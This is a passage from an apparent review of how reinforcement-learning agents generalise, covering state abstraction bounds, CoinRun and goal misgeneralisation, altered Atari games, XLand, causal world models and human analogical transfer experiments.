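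Exact conditions for treating situations as equivalent are often too strict. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) points out that they allow no merging in environments where no two situations are exactly alike, and studies approximate abstractions, which treat nearly identical situations as equivalent. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) holds that an abstraction should preserve near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn, and reduce the time an agent spends on planning or learning. An abstraction can meet all three criteria in one task and still be useless in another.

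### When rewards and transitions change

Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, show this in a 3 × 3 grid where the agent earns 1 for moving from the middle column into the right column. Moving right is always a good choice, so an abstraction that merges all nine squares still allows the best policy. They call such an abstraction reward-maximising. Another abstraction merges the three squares in each column, leaving three abstract states. It is reward-predictive, because it lets the agent predict the rewards that will follow from any sequence of actions:

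E[R₁, …, R_t | s, a₁, …, a_t] = E[R₁, …, R_t | φ(s), a₁, …, a_t]

Here E means the expected value and R₁ to R_t are the rewards after each action.

In a second task, a different column gives the reward and a barrier is in a different place. The agent now has to know its column to decide whether to go left or right. It can work out a new policy with three abstract states, but not with one. The reward-maximising abstraction discarded the column because the first task did not require it, much as Chollet's short program discarded information that mattered only in the test. A reward-predictive abstraction has to predict the results of bad actions as well as good ones, so it keeps more of the information a new goal might require.

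Lehnert and colleagues then tried every possible way of grouping nine states, of which there are 21,147. They scored each grouping in one task on how much reward it let the agent earn and on how accurately it predicted rewards. They tested the top 5 percent on each measure in other tasks. Agents earned more on average in the new tasks when they used the groupings that predicted rewards well. This held in column worlds, in randomly generated tasks that shared a hidden grouping, and in grid mazes where no grouping was free of loss. In the mazes, the advantage shrank when the groupings could have only three abstract states, because an agent needs to know its position to find its way.

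In a further experiment, the agents had to learn by trial and error. The researchers took two 10 × 10 mazes that were mirror images of each other and added an irrelevant variable to each state, either a light that was on or off at random or a random colour in the right half of the maze. Each agent faced five tasks in a row and received only a state number from 0 to 199, without being told that two numbers might mean the same square. The reward-predictive agent learned one abstraction for the light and one for the colours in the first two tasks, then reused them in the other three, including in the opposite maze. The reward-maximising agent reused an abstraction only in the third task, which was identical to the first.

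These tasks were tiny, and most of them were constructed to share a structure. As Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge, an abstraction that merges columns doesn't help in a world arranged in rows. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (2022) adds that if the information a representation keeps is irrelevant to the next task, the agent has to learn a new representation from the original detailed states. In the door puzzle, an agent trained in rooms with useless blue balls could ignore them and still predict every reward. If a later task required fetching a ball, its representation would lack the information it needed.

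One precaution is to compare several tasks before discarding any features. The algorithm of Walsh and colleagues solves a number of source tasks and keeps every feature that the abstraction needs in at least one of them. The optimality results in the table then also hold in new tasks, provided there are enough source tasks. The kept features may not be sufficient if there are only a few source tasks or the new task is unusual.

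### Skills that do not depend on location

An abstraction can only merge the states it receives, so how those states are described also matters. Suppose an agent's description of the door puzzle uses map coordinates, and the agent learns to fetch the key by walking to column 2, row 5. On a new map with the key elsewhere, this skill takes the agent to an empty square. If the description instead gives the key's position relative to the agent, such as three squares ahead and one to the left, the agent can learn a way of approaching keys that works on both maps.

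Konidaris and Barto's *Building Portable Options* makes this distinction for options, which are skills that an agent can use as if they were single actions. An agent usually learns options in problem-space, the state space of its current task. The paper proposes learning them in agent-space, a set of features that are present in every task and always mean the same thing. An agent can reuse such an option in any later task with the same agent-space, even if the problem-space is different.

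Describing the key's position relative to the agent is an abstraction, since it merges all the places on the map from which the key appears three squares ahead and one to the left. It can also merge too much, because a door straight ahead may look the same whether it leads to the goal or to an empty room. *Learning Portable Representations* notes that abstractions built from the agent's own viewpoint are necessarily non-Markov and therefore insufficient for planning. It proposes adding information about the current task, which the agent learns for itself. In the door puzzle, this could be a record of which door leads where.

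Agent-centred features remove the dependence on location but not on colour, because "red key three squares ahead" still refers to red. Vereecken and colleagues went further and described states by predictions of outcomes, meaning features of the environment relevant to reward but not specific to one task. Their agents learned skills from demonstrations and then learned new tasks considerably faster. Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features*, used features shared by a sequence of tasks to learn a shaping function, which guides an agent towards promising states. This function significantly improved performance in a later related task.

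### A bound for tests that start in new places

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) analyses agents that train on small versions of a task and then face larger ones. The agent does not observe the full state, so it bases its choices on its history, the sequence of observations and actions so far. An episode can last any number of steps, so there are infinitely many histories and training cannot cover them all. The agent therefore uses a function φ that maps every history to one of a finite number of abstract states.

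Training and test have the same rules, rewards and possible observations. They differ only in their starting states, which may not overlap at all. For example, every training episode might begin close to the goal and every test episode far from it.

Their Theorem 1 limits how much return the agent can lose in the test:

J(π*, test) − J(π_φ, test) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_d [A(d) + O(d)]

A(d) = ‖ε_r^φ‖_d + (γ/2) V_max ‖ε_p^φ‖_d

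O(d) = ‖ε_r^OOD‖_d′ + (γ/2) V_max ‖ε_p^OOD‖_d′

The symbols mean the following:

- J(π, test) is the expected discounted return of policy π from the test starting states.
- π* is the best possible policy in the test, and π_φ is the policy that is optimal in the abstract version of the training task.
- γ is the discount factor, here below 1.
- V_max is the largest possible return, equal to the largest reward for one step divided by 1 − γ.
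- d records how often the agent visits each combination of history and action in the test, with earlier visits counting more. The sum Σ_d has two parts, one for an agent that follows π* and one for an agent that follows π_φ.
- d′ contains the same visits, added up over all the histories in each abstract state.
- ε_r^φ is the difference between the true rewards and those in the abstract model of the test task, and ε_p^φ is the same difference for transition probabilities.
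- ε_r^OOD and ε_p^OOD are the differences in rewards and transitions between the abstract models of the training and test tasks.
- The double bars with a subscript mean the average size of an error, weighted by those visits. A large error in a situation the agent hardly ever reaches adds little.

A(d) is the approximation error, which comes from merging histories that are not fully equivalent. O(d) is the out-of-distribution estimation error, which comes from learning in one task and acting in another. Unlimited training would not remove O(d), because the agent would perfect only the training task. Mustakim and Lehnert give the example of an agent that masters long division and then has to navigate.

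Suppose γ = 0.9 and the largest one-step reward is 1, so V_max is 10. If every error is zero except an out-of-distribution transition error of 0.02, the bound is 10 × 2 × 0.45 × 10 × 0.02 = 1.8. If that error is 0.12, the bound is 10.8, which is more than the largest possible return, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Mustakim and Lehnert distinguish four reasons why an agent may choose badly in the test:

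- **Type 1:** The abstraction merges histories that require different actions. An abstract state that does not record whether the agent has the key would cause this error in the door puzzle.
- **Type 2:** The agent trained for too few steps to learn about all the abstract states.
- **Type 3:** The test takes the agent into abstract states that it rarely or never visited in training.
- **Type 4:** The abstract training and test tasks are different, so the best policy for one makes mistakes in the other.

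Adding abstract states reduces type 1 errors, because the agent can make more distinctions. But the agent then has to learn about more situations separately, and the test is more likely to include abstract states it has never visited.

### The sign chain

Mustakim and Lehnert's simplest example is a row of squares with the goal in the middle. Starting points A and C are on one side, B and D on the other, with C and D further out. At its starting point, the agent sees an arrow that shows which way to go. After that it sees only blank squares until it reaches the goal.

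Three abstract states are enough:

| Abstract state | Histories it contains | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Saw "right" | All that began with a right arrow and have not reached the goal | Move right |
| Saw "left" | All that began with a left arrow and have not reached the goal | Move left |
| Goal | All that have reached the goal | None, since the episode is over |

Suppose A is two squares from the goal and C is ten, and the agent trains from A and B. Starting at A, it sees a right arrow and learns that moving right in the abstract state "saw right" leads to the goal. Starting at B, it learns to move left after a left arrow. In the test, it starts at C and sees a right arrow, so it is in "saw right" and moves right. The next square is blank, but the agent's history still begins with a right arrow, so it moves right again. It reaches the goal after ten moves, although it had never been on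 most of those squares before the test.

An agent that treats every history as a separate state has trouble after its second move, when it has gone right twice without finding the goal. This never happened in training, because the second move from A ended the episode. Mustakim and Lehnert found that such an agent soon did no better than one acting at random. An agent with too few abstract states would also fail. If "saw right" and "saw left" were the same abstract state, the agent would have to use the same policy for both arrows.

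The choice of training starts matters even with the right abstraction. An agent trained only from A and C fails from B and D. It has practised at two distances, but every arrow it has seen pointed right, so it has never visited "saw left" and has not learned what to do there. This is a type 3 error. The agent needed practice with both arrows more than at different distances.

The sign chain also shows that the bound can be much too pessimistic. With γ = 0.9, an agent that moves right from A spends two steps in "saw right" and reaches the goal on the second, so the average probability of reaching the goal from this abstract state is 0.9/1.9, or 0.47. From C, the average is only 0.06, because most of the moves lead to another blank square. The abstract models therefore differ, and the transition terms in the bound are not zero. Mustakim and Lehnert describe the type 1 and type 4 errors as zero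 in this task, which is true of the agent's choices, since moving right is best in both models. So the agent can succeed even when the terms in the bound are not small.

### The warm-cold experiment

The second example is based on the children's game of hot and cold. An agent moves up, down, left or right on an infinite grid, and after each move learns only whether it is now closer to the goal (warm) or further away (cold). It never observes its position, and Mustakim and Lehnert point out that it doesn't need to. It only has to work out which of eight directions to travel in, and the same eight are enough at any distance from the goal.

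The abstraction in the experiment kept only the last few actions and observations. For starting points within three steps of the goal, the researchers listed every recent history that could occur, along with how often each action was best. The agent used this list as its policy, choosing at random when its recent history was not on the list. Because the researchers enumerated the histories instead of having the agent learn by trial and error, type 2 errors could not occur.

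They tested the agent from points 50 steps away and counted the moves that were not optimal. It made the fewest mistakes with a history of about four steps, and significantly more with one or two. An agent that remembers only that its last move was up and made it warmer makes a type 1 error, because it cannot tell whether to continue up or whether it is now level with the goal and should turn left or right.

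Histories longer than four steps also led to more mistakes. Each step has eight possible combinations of action and observation, so there are up to 4,096 histories of four steps and almost 17 million of eight. Long histories also contain more information about how far away the goal is. An agent that starts three steps from the goal can get warmer at most three times in a row before it arrives, unless it first walks away, whereas long runs of "warm" are normal from 50 steps away. The agent therefore met many histories that were not on its list. It still chose well when its history was on the list, and the extra mistakes were type 3 errors, caused by moving at random when the history was missing.

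When both training and test began near the goal, the agent made only about two mistakes, roughly the number of moves it needs to find out which way to go. From further away, it made more mistakes in total but no more relative to the distance.

### How the number of abstract states affects the bound

Mustakim and Lehnert also derive a formula for this trade-off, their Corollary 1. If n is the number of abstract states, |A| the number of actions and T the number of training steps, the loss in the test is at most on the order of

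1/n^|A| + (1 − u)ε + u + B, where u = (n − 1)/(T + n − 1).

The first term stands for approximation error. ε is the agent's remaining error in abstract states it visited during training, and B is a limit on type 4 errors. The quantity u is the expected share of test visits that fall in abstract states the agent never visited in training.

The formula for u follows from an assumption about how often the agent visits each abstract state. Mustakim and Lehnert assume that every possible set of visit frequencies is equally likely, and that the training and test frequencies are independent. If an abstract state has frequency p in training, the probability of missing it in T independent visits is (1 − p)^T. Averaging this over all possible values of p gives (n − 1)/(T + n − 1). Here are some values:

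| Abstract states (n) | u with T = 1,000 | u with T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.007 | 0.00007 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.91 |

After 1,000 training steps, an agent with eight abstract states should almost never enter one it hasn't visited, while an agent with 1,000 abstract states should do so about half the time. These figures are rough, because the corollary gives only an order of magnitude, without constant factors, and real visits are neither independent nor uniformly distributed. In the sign chain, an agent training from A and C never visits "saw left", however long it trains.

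The first term is less well supported. The lemma behind it gives a limit on reward errors that shrinks as n^(−1/|A|), much more slowly than 1/n^|A|. With eight abstract states and four actions, the lemma's expression is 0.59 and the corollary's is 0.0002. The lemma's expression for transition errors, n^(−1/(n|A|)), rises from 0.94 at n = 8 to 0.998 at n = 1,000. The claim that adding abstract states helps at first is therefore better supported by the warm-cold experiment than by the corollary.

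### Limits, and the case of very large models

Mustakim and Lehnert take the abstraction as given and leave open how an agent could learn a good one, which is the hardest part in practice. They also consider only one abstraction at a time, though they suggest that a library of abstractions would make agents more flexible.

The theory also assumes that the rules and the set of possible observations stay the same. It covers a longer corridor or a larger map, but not a lid that opens with a lever. It also doesn't explain how an agent could cope with a colour it has never seen. If blue was not among the possible observations, φ does not assign an abstract state to a history that contains a blue door. Someone could add blue to the set and define φ to ignore colour, but they would then have solved the problem for the agent.

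Mustakim and Lehnert conclude that small, finite abstract state spaces are necessary for generalising to more complex tasks, and they suggest reducing the number of abstract states instead of making models larger. This is hard to accept as a claim about model size, because the language-model agents that now solve unfamiliar interactive games are based on some of the largest networks ever trained.

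The theory does not really conflict with that success, because Theorem 1 is only an upper limit on the loss. It can show that a small abstract state space is good enough, but not that a large one must fail. The corollary also allows many abstract states if there is enough training, and very large models train on enormous amounts of data. With 1,000 abstract states, for example, u falls from 0.50 to 0.01 as T rises from 1,000 to 100,000.

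The corollary also assumes that an agent's predictions are arbitrary in abstract states it has not visited. This is reasonable for an agent that looks up its actions in a list, like the one in the warm-cold experiment. But a neural network can respond to a new history as it learned to respond to similar ones, so its action in an unvisited abstract state need not be random.

A network's size also doesn't determine how many situations it distinguishes. A network with billions of weights could solve the sign chain by responding only to the first arrow, and it would then have the same three abstract states as the ideal agent. A much smaller network could fail by responding to the exact number of blank squares. The success of large models is evidence against limiting the number of weights, but it doesn't show how many situations those models treat as equivalent.

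## How varied the experience behind a concept must be

An agent must learn which differences between situations matter, but its training may not contain that information. In the sign chain, practising at two distances did not help an agent that had only seen arrows pointing right. Researchers have studied this problem by varying the number of levels an agent trains on, the position of a single object, and the range of tasks the agent meets.

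### Two features that always occur together

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level, jumps over obstacles, avoids enemies and earns its only reward by touching a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent's training therefore covers only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Right-hand wall here | No right-hand wall here |
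|---|---|---|
| **Coin here** | Reward | Never happens |
| **No coin here** | Never happens | No reward |

Each of the two missing combinations could bring a reward or not, so four rules fit the agent's experience perfectly. The reward could come from the coin, from the wall, from either one, or only from both together. Extra levels of the same kind don't rule out any of these, because they repeat combinations the agent has already met. The number of rules that fit grows quickly with the number of features. If three features always occur together, six of the eight combinations are missing, and 2⁶ = 64 rules fit.

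A level with the coin in the middle can supply both missing combinations. An agent that touches the coin there learns that reaching the wall is not necessary, and one that runs past the coin to the wall learns that reaching it is not enough. An agent can learn both in a single attempt by running to the wall first and then going back for the coin.

Goodman's emeralds present the same difficulty, but an experimenter can move a coin at any time, whereas examining an emerald after the chosen date means waiting for that date.

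### More levels from the same generator

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun to measure how many training levels an agent needs to generalize. They trained each agent for 256 million time steps, either on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply, and then tested it on new levels from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a simple three-layer network and by a deeper one.

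| Training levels | Simple network, training | Simple network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved almost all of those levels but only two thirds of the new ones. After training on 4,000 levels, the deeper network did nearly as well on new levels as on its training levels, while the simple one still did 12 points worse on new levels. How much variety an agent needs therefore depends on how it learns. People can sometimes apply an idea to a new problem after hearing just two analogous stories.

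How much variety is needed also depends on the task. After training on 1,000 randomly generated mazes, the deeper network (with a memory added) solved 92 percent of those mazes and 68 percent of new ones. It needed 64,000 training mazes to bring the difference below one percentage point.

An agent's experience can be made more varied without adding levels. With only 500 CoinRun levels, Cobbe and colleagues improved test scores by covering parts of the picture with randomly coloured rectangles during training. Making the agent's actions more random helped even more, probably because it took the agent into situations it would otherwise have avoided.

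*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where each attempt began at the first level and continued until the agent failed. These agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general.

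All these tests used the same generator for training and test levels, so the coin in CoinRun was at the right-hand end in both. An agent that ignored the coin and ran to the wall could also have solved 98 percent of the levels.

### The diversity hypothesis

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues examined what a CoinRun network had learned to detect. They looked for features, patterns of activity inside the network that respond to something in the picture, and traced how each affected the network's estimate of its chance of finishing the level. Some features responded to coins, others to enemies or buzzsaws.

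To check that the network used these features, the researchers edited its weights to blind it to buzzsaws. The share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while failures from other causes hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it failed 32.2 percent of levels because of them, so the edited network must have had some other way of detecting them.

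The researchers could find features like these only in networks trained on many levels. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, which holds that features people can interpret tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training is varied enough at that level. Without enough variety, a network can do well by memorising, so it gains nothing from general features. The "if" half holds less strictly, because a feature also has to be relevant to the task.

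Hilton and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training two networks on each of several numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged eight features of each network. These are the averages:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level lasted, and its features responded to irrelevant objects in the background. But the judgements were subjective, the judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

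Counting levels can be misleading because the experience has to vary at the same level of abstraction as the concept. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects, and the network's interpretable features were the ones for objects. The game uses only a handful of visual patterns, and the network's low-level features appeared to be mostly memorised arrangements of colour. Similarly, 100,000 levels can all have different layouts and still all have the coin next to the wall.

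### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin at the right-hand end of each level, then moved it to random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *CoinRun* (2023) reports the same failure in an agent trained on 100,000 levels.

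An agent that scores badly might simply be incompetent, so Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test. For an agent's path τ through the test environment, it compares two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first probability adds up the probability of the path under many possible reward functions R, assuming the agent is trying to maximise that reward. The second adds up the path's probability under many arbitrary policies d. The weights η express how plausible each reward function or policy is before anyone sees the path. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the test reward is low but the first probability is, on average, higher than the second. In a small grid world, this method gave a 99.99 percent probability that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and a 7 percent probability for an agent that got stuck.

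Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, and more randomisation reduced it further. An agent in a maze game was harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues trained it to find cheese in the top right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese in larger and larger regions around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that an agent that heads for the corner can still get rewarded when the cheese is a few squares away, while an agent that jumps over a coin in the middle of a level gets no reward.

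If the training data fit several rules, the agent's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, although nothing in its training favoured colour over shape.

Even two parts of one agent can learn different rules from the same experience. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its actions, and a critic, which predicted its return. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there, and the highest to positions just in front of the wall. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the actor had also learned to aim for the wall, it should have stopped there, but the agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it got that far.

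### Atari games made easier

Atari agents usually train on a single version of each game, so they can come to rely on any regularity in that version. In Pong, the computer's paddle moves up and down with the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work found that agents learn to rely on the computer's paddle. Maps of which parts of the picture influence an agent don't reveal this, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

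In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the games themselves. They edited the simulated console's memory to make more than 200 altered versions of Atari games, most of them intended to be easier for people. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still after returning the ball. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars are stopped.

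Agents were tested on altered versions of 17 games after 200 million frames of training on the originals. Every type of agent did worse overall on the altered games. For comparison, about 130 people recruited online played 15 games, each with one altered version. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes and the altered version for 15 more. People scored higher on the altered version than on the original in 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the alteration added police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze.

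IMPALA was the most robust of the standard deep learning agents, but its scores fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games. Its average on the wider set of altered games was still above that of expert human players, because it had started so high. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their properties instead of a picture. These agents handled changes of colour well, but their scores still fell sharply after most changes to how a game worked.

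The comparison somewhat favors people. The researchers chose alterations that most agents handled badly and that they expected people to handle well. People also played the altered version last, after the most practice, and brought a lifetime of experience to the game. They knew from crossing roads that stopped cars are easier to avoid, but no car had ever stopped during the agents' training. A change that makes a game easier for people can therefore still be very different from anything an agent was trained on.

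Still, the results are strong evidence that high scores in the original games came partly from rules that work only in those games. If the Pong agents had followed only the ball, they would have returned it just as well against a motionless opponent.

### Very large families of tasks

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind trained agents on a vast range of games instead of adding variety to one. They created XLand, a simulated 3D world in which each task combines a landscape, a goal for each player and a set of other players. A program builds the goals from relations such as "near", "holding" and "seeing". For example, an agent might have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent observes its goal and a first-person view, but not its reward.

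Choosing tasks at random from a fixed range did not work well, because many were too hard or too easy to learn from. The training program therefore tested each proposed task before using it. It kept a task only if random actions did badly on it and the agent did better but had not yet mastered it. As a result, the training tasks changed as the agent improved.

The researchers kept 11,746 test tasks separate from training, made from 1,678 combinations of landscape and game, each with seven different sets of other players. The final agent earned some reward in 95 percent of them, including every one that people could solve. Its median score was 112 percent of a reference score based on the best mixture of trained agents. On 42 hand-designed tasks that it had not played in training, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag, it averaged 585 out of 900, at least 65 percent of the best possible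 score.

Earning "some reward" is an easy standard, since the agent only has to satisfy the goal for one of 900 time steps. The agent also moved things around until it recognised that it had reached its goal, a strategy that is useful in many games and can work without a good idea of how the particular game should go. The test tasks had the same physics, kinds of object and relations as the training tasks, and differed mostly in how they combined them.

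In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) also varied the rules of the world. In this version of XLand, putting two objects together can make them disappear and a third appear. When the agent doesn't know these rules, it has to discover them by experiment. There are more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The agent, called AdA, gets several attempts at each one and remembers earlier attempts, but its network's weights do not change during the test.

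AdA improved about as quickly as trained human players on hand-designed tasks it had never seen. In training, it had learned how to experiment and use the results. This is not zero-shot transfer by Kirk and colleagues' definition, because AdA uses what it learns in one attempt in the next.

Varied training alone was not enough for this. An agent with an ordinary recurrent network, which compresses its past into a fixed set of numbers, could not adapt to these tasks. Agents that could look back at stored experience did much better. The choice, number and complexity of training tasks also affected how well AdA adapted.

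### What an agent must know to cope with every shift

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes with a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. It can therefore be used to predict what will happen when someone changes a variable, which correlations alone cannot.

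The measure of success is regret:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

U is utility, the quantity that the agent should maximise. The theorem requires the following:

- The agent makes one decision, which does not affect any of the environment variables that its utility depends on. Betting on whether a door is open meets this condition, but walking over to open it does not.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment. Otherwise, the agent could do well without knowing anything about them.
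- Regret is at most δ after every local intervention on the environment variables, and after every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. It can fix the value, shift it or swap it for its opposite. It can also hide information from the agent.
- The environment variables include every common cause of the others, and each has a finite number of possible values. The agent does not have to observe them all.

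The agent can be told which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so any knowledge it needs in that case it also needs when it must detect the change itself. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, and the exceptions require probabilities or utilities that happen to cancel exactly.

In the proof, we work out the causal model by observing when the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a door is open or shut and earns 1 for a correct bet. We want to know the probability p that the door is open when someone sets a switch to "on". We can observe the agent's bets, but not the door.

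With the switch on, the agent bets "open", so p is above one half. If someone also forces the door shut, it bets "shut". Now mix these interventions: with probability q someone only sets the switch, and otherwise they also force the door shut. The agent knows q but not which of the two has happened. A bet on "open" is worth qp, and a bet on "shut" is worth 1 − qp. These are equal when

q = 1/(2p)

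If the agent changes from "shut" to "open" at q = 0.625, then p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. Repeating the process with the switch set to "off" might give a probability of 0.1. The difference shows that the switch affects the door. The full proof applies this method to one variable at a time, working backwards from the variables that directly affect utility.

If the agent's decisions are optimal, they determine the whole causal model of everything that affects its utility. If regret is small but not zero, the model is approximate, its errors grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be undetectable. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

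The coin and the wall illustrate a more general problem. If two causal models fit the training data equally well but require different decisions after some change, no learning method can guarantee low regret after every change without more data or an assumption that favours one of the models.

The theorem covers fewer cases than its summary suggests. Its first condition excludes most reinforcement learning, where actions change the situation and so affect later rewards. Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended but do not prove it. The theorem also requires an agent to succeed after every local intervention on every variable. Each experiment above tested far fewer interventions. For example, an agent that copes with a moved coin has shown only that it can handle changes in one variable.

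It gives no guarantee for other kinds of change, such as new variables, new goals, and selection effects, where the way someone collects the situations creates misleading correlations. Richens and Everitt do show that an exact causal model is enough to find the best policy for a new goal that depends on the same variables, but an agent could contain that information without being able to use it.

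"Learned a causal model" also means only that someone who knew the utility function and could observe the agent's decisions after every intervention could reconstruct the model. An enormous table listing the right decision for every intervention would qualify. The theorem therefore requires the agent to have certain information, but not to represent causes in any particular way.

### Better concepts or wider coverage?

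Varied training could improve test scores without giving the agent a better concept. It may only enlarge the domain of acquisition to include the test cases, as with the agent that had already trained on every colour of door.

This objection applies to the agents that trained with 2 percent of coins in random places, because those levels were of the same kind as the test levels. The result shows that a small amount of extra experience can correct a wrong goal, but not that the agents could go beyond their experience. XLand is harder to judge because its test games were new, but some of its hundreds of thousands of training games may have been very similar to them.

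The objection has less force against an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). Agents trained on CoinRun levels with the coin somewhere in the rightmost 20 percent went on to collect coins anywhere in a level. But CoinRun's picture is centred on the agent, so a coin in the middle of a level can look much like one near the end. This may explain part of the transfer.

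A better comparison would control for distance from the training experience. One group of agents could train with the coin between 95 and 100 percent of the way along the level, and another between 80 and 100 percent, with the same number of levels for each group. The test would then place the coin at 55 percent for the first group and 40 percent for the second, so that each coin is 40 points from the nearest training position. If variety helps only by widening the range of positions covered in training, the two groups should do about equally well. If it also gives agents a better concept of the goal, the second group should do better, even though its coin is further from the end of the level.

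A second check would use situations where the better concept leads to a mistake. In the door puzzle, an agent that has learned "fetch the matching key" should go to the blue key even in a room where only the red key opens the blue door. An agent that had trained on many similar rooms without learning this concept would have no particular reason to make that mistake with a colour it had never seen.

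## Recognising that a concept applies and fitting it to new objects

An agent that has learned "fetch the matching key" may still walk past the key when it meets a blue door. It has to recognise that the concept applies, then work out which object in the room is the matching key. Experiments since 1980 show that people can completely fail to recognise that an idea is relevant, yet apply it easily once told to.

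### The radiation problem

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue in their path. Weak rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they are strong only where they meet. Of 50 students who had no help, 8 percent thought of it.

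Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off and a small group would not. The general splits the army into small groups, which arrive by different roads at the same time. Ten students who read this story were told to use it as a hint, and all ten found the solution with the rays.

A later experiment tested whether students would notice the connection for themselves. They memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a memory test, and then received the radiation problem. Of the 12 students told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved the problem, compared with 3 of the 15 who were not told. Questionnaire answers suggest that perhaps one student in the second group had noticed the connection. Both groups recalled about three quarters of the fortress story, so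 forgetting does not explain the difference.

Without the irrelevant stories, 41 percent found the solution unprompted, and the total rose to 76 percent after a hint. Students who had begun work on the problem before reading the story were no more likely to notice its relevance. These groups were small, but *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, a replication by Bauernschmidt, found the same difficulty. People who read the story but got no hint did no better than people who had never read it.

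In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) then looked for ways to make people notice that a story applied to a new problem. Asking people to summarise a single story, or stating its underlying principle, helped little, but having them compare two stories helped more. In the second story, a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a circle of firefighters throw their buckets of water at once. People who wrote down what the two stories had in common often formed a schema, a general description of the shared method, and the quality of this description predicted whether they would solve the radiation problem.

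Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether the benefit came from comparing two stories or just from reading them. Each group had 19 or 20 students. The table gives the percentage who found the solution.

| What the students did | Before a hint | Before or after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Read two relevant stories and compared them | 47 | 68 |
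| Read two relevant stories without comparing them | 16 | 74 |
| Read one relevant and one unrelated story and compared them | 16 | 53 |
| Read one relevant and one unrelated story without comparing them | 25 | 30 |

Among students with two relevant stories, comparing the stories made a large difference before the hint and none afterwards. The students could already carry out the method, and comparison helped them notice that it applied.

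The benefit also largely disappeared when students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire between the stories and the problem. Only 11 percent of those who had compared the stories then found the solution unprompted, about the same as with no story. After a hint, the figure rose to 71 percent. In later experiments, Catrambone and Holyoak obtained unprompted transfer after a week, but only by using three stories, asking detailed questions about them and rewording the problem to emphasise what it shared with the stories.

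### What brings a concept to mind

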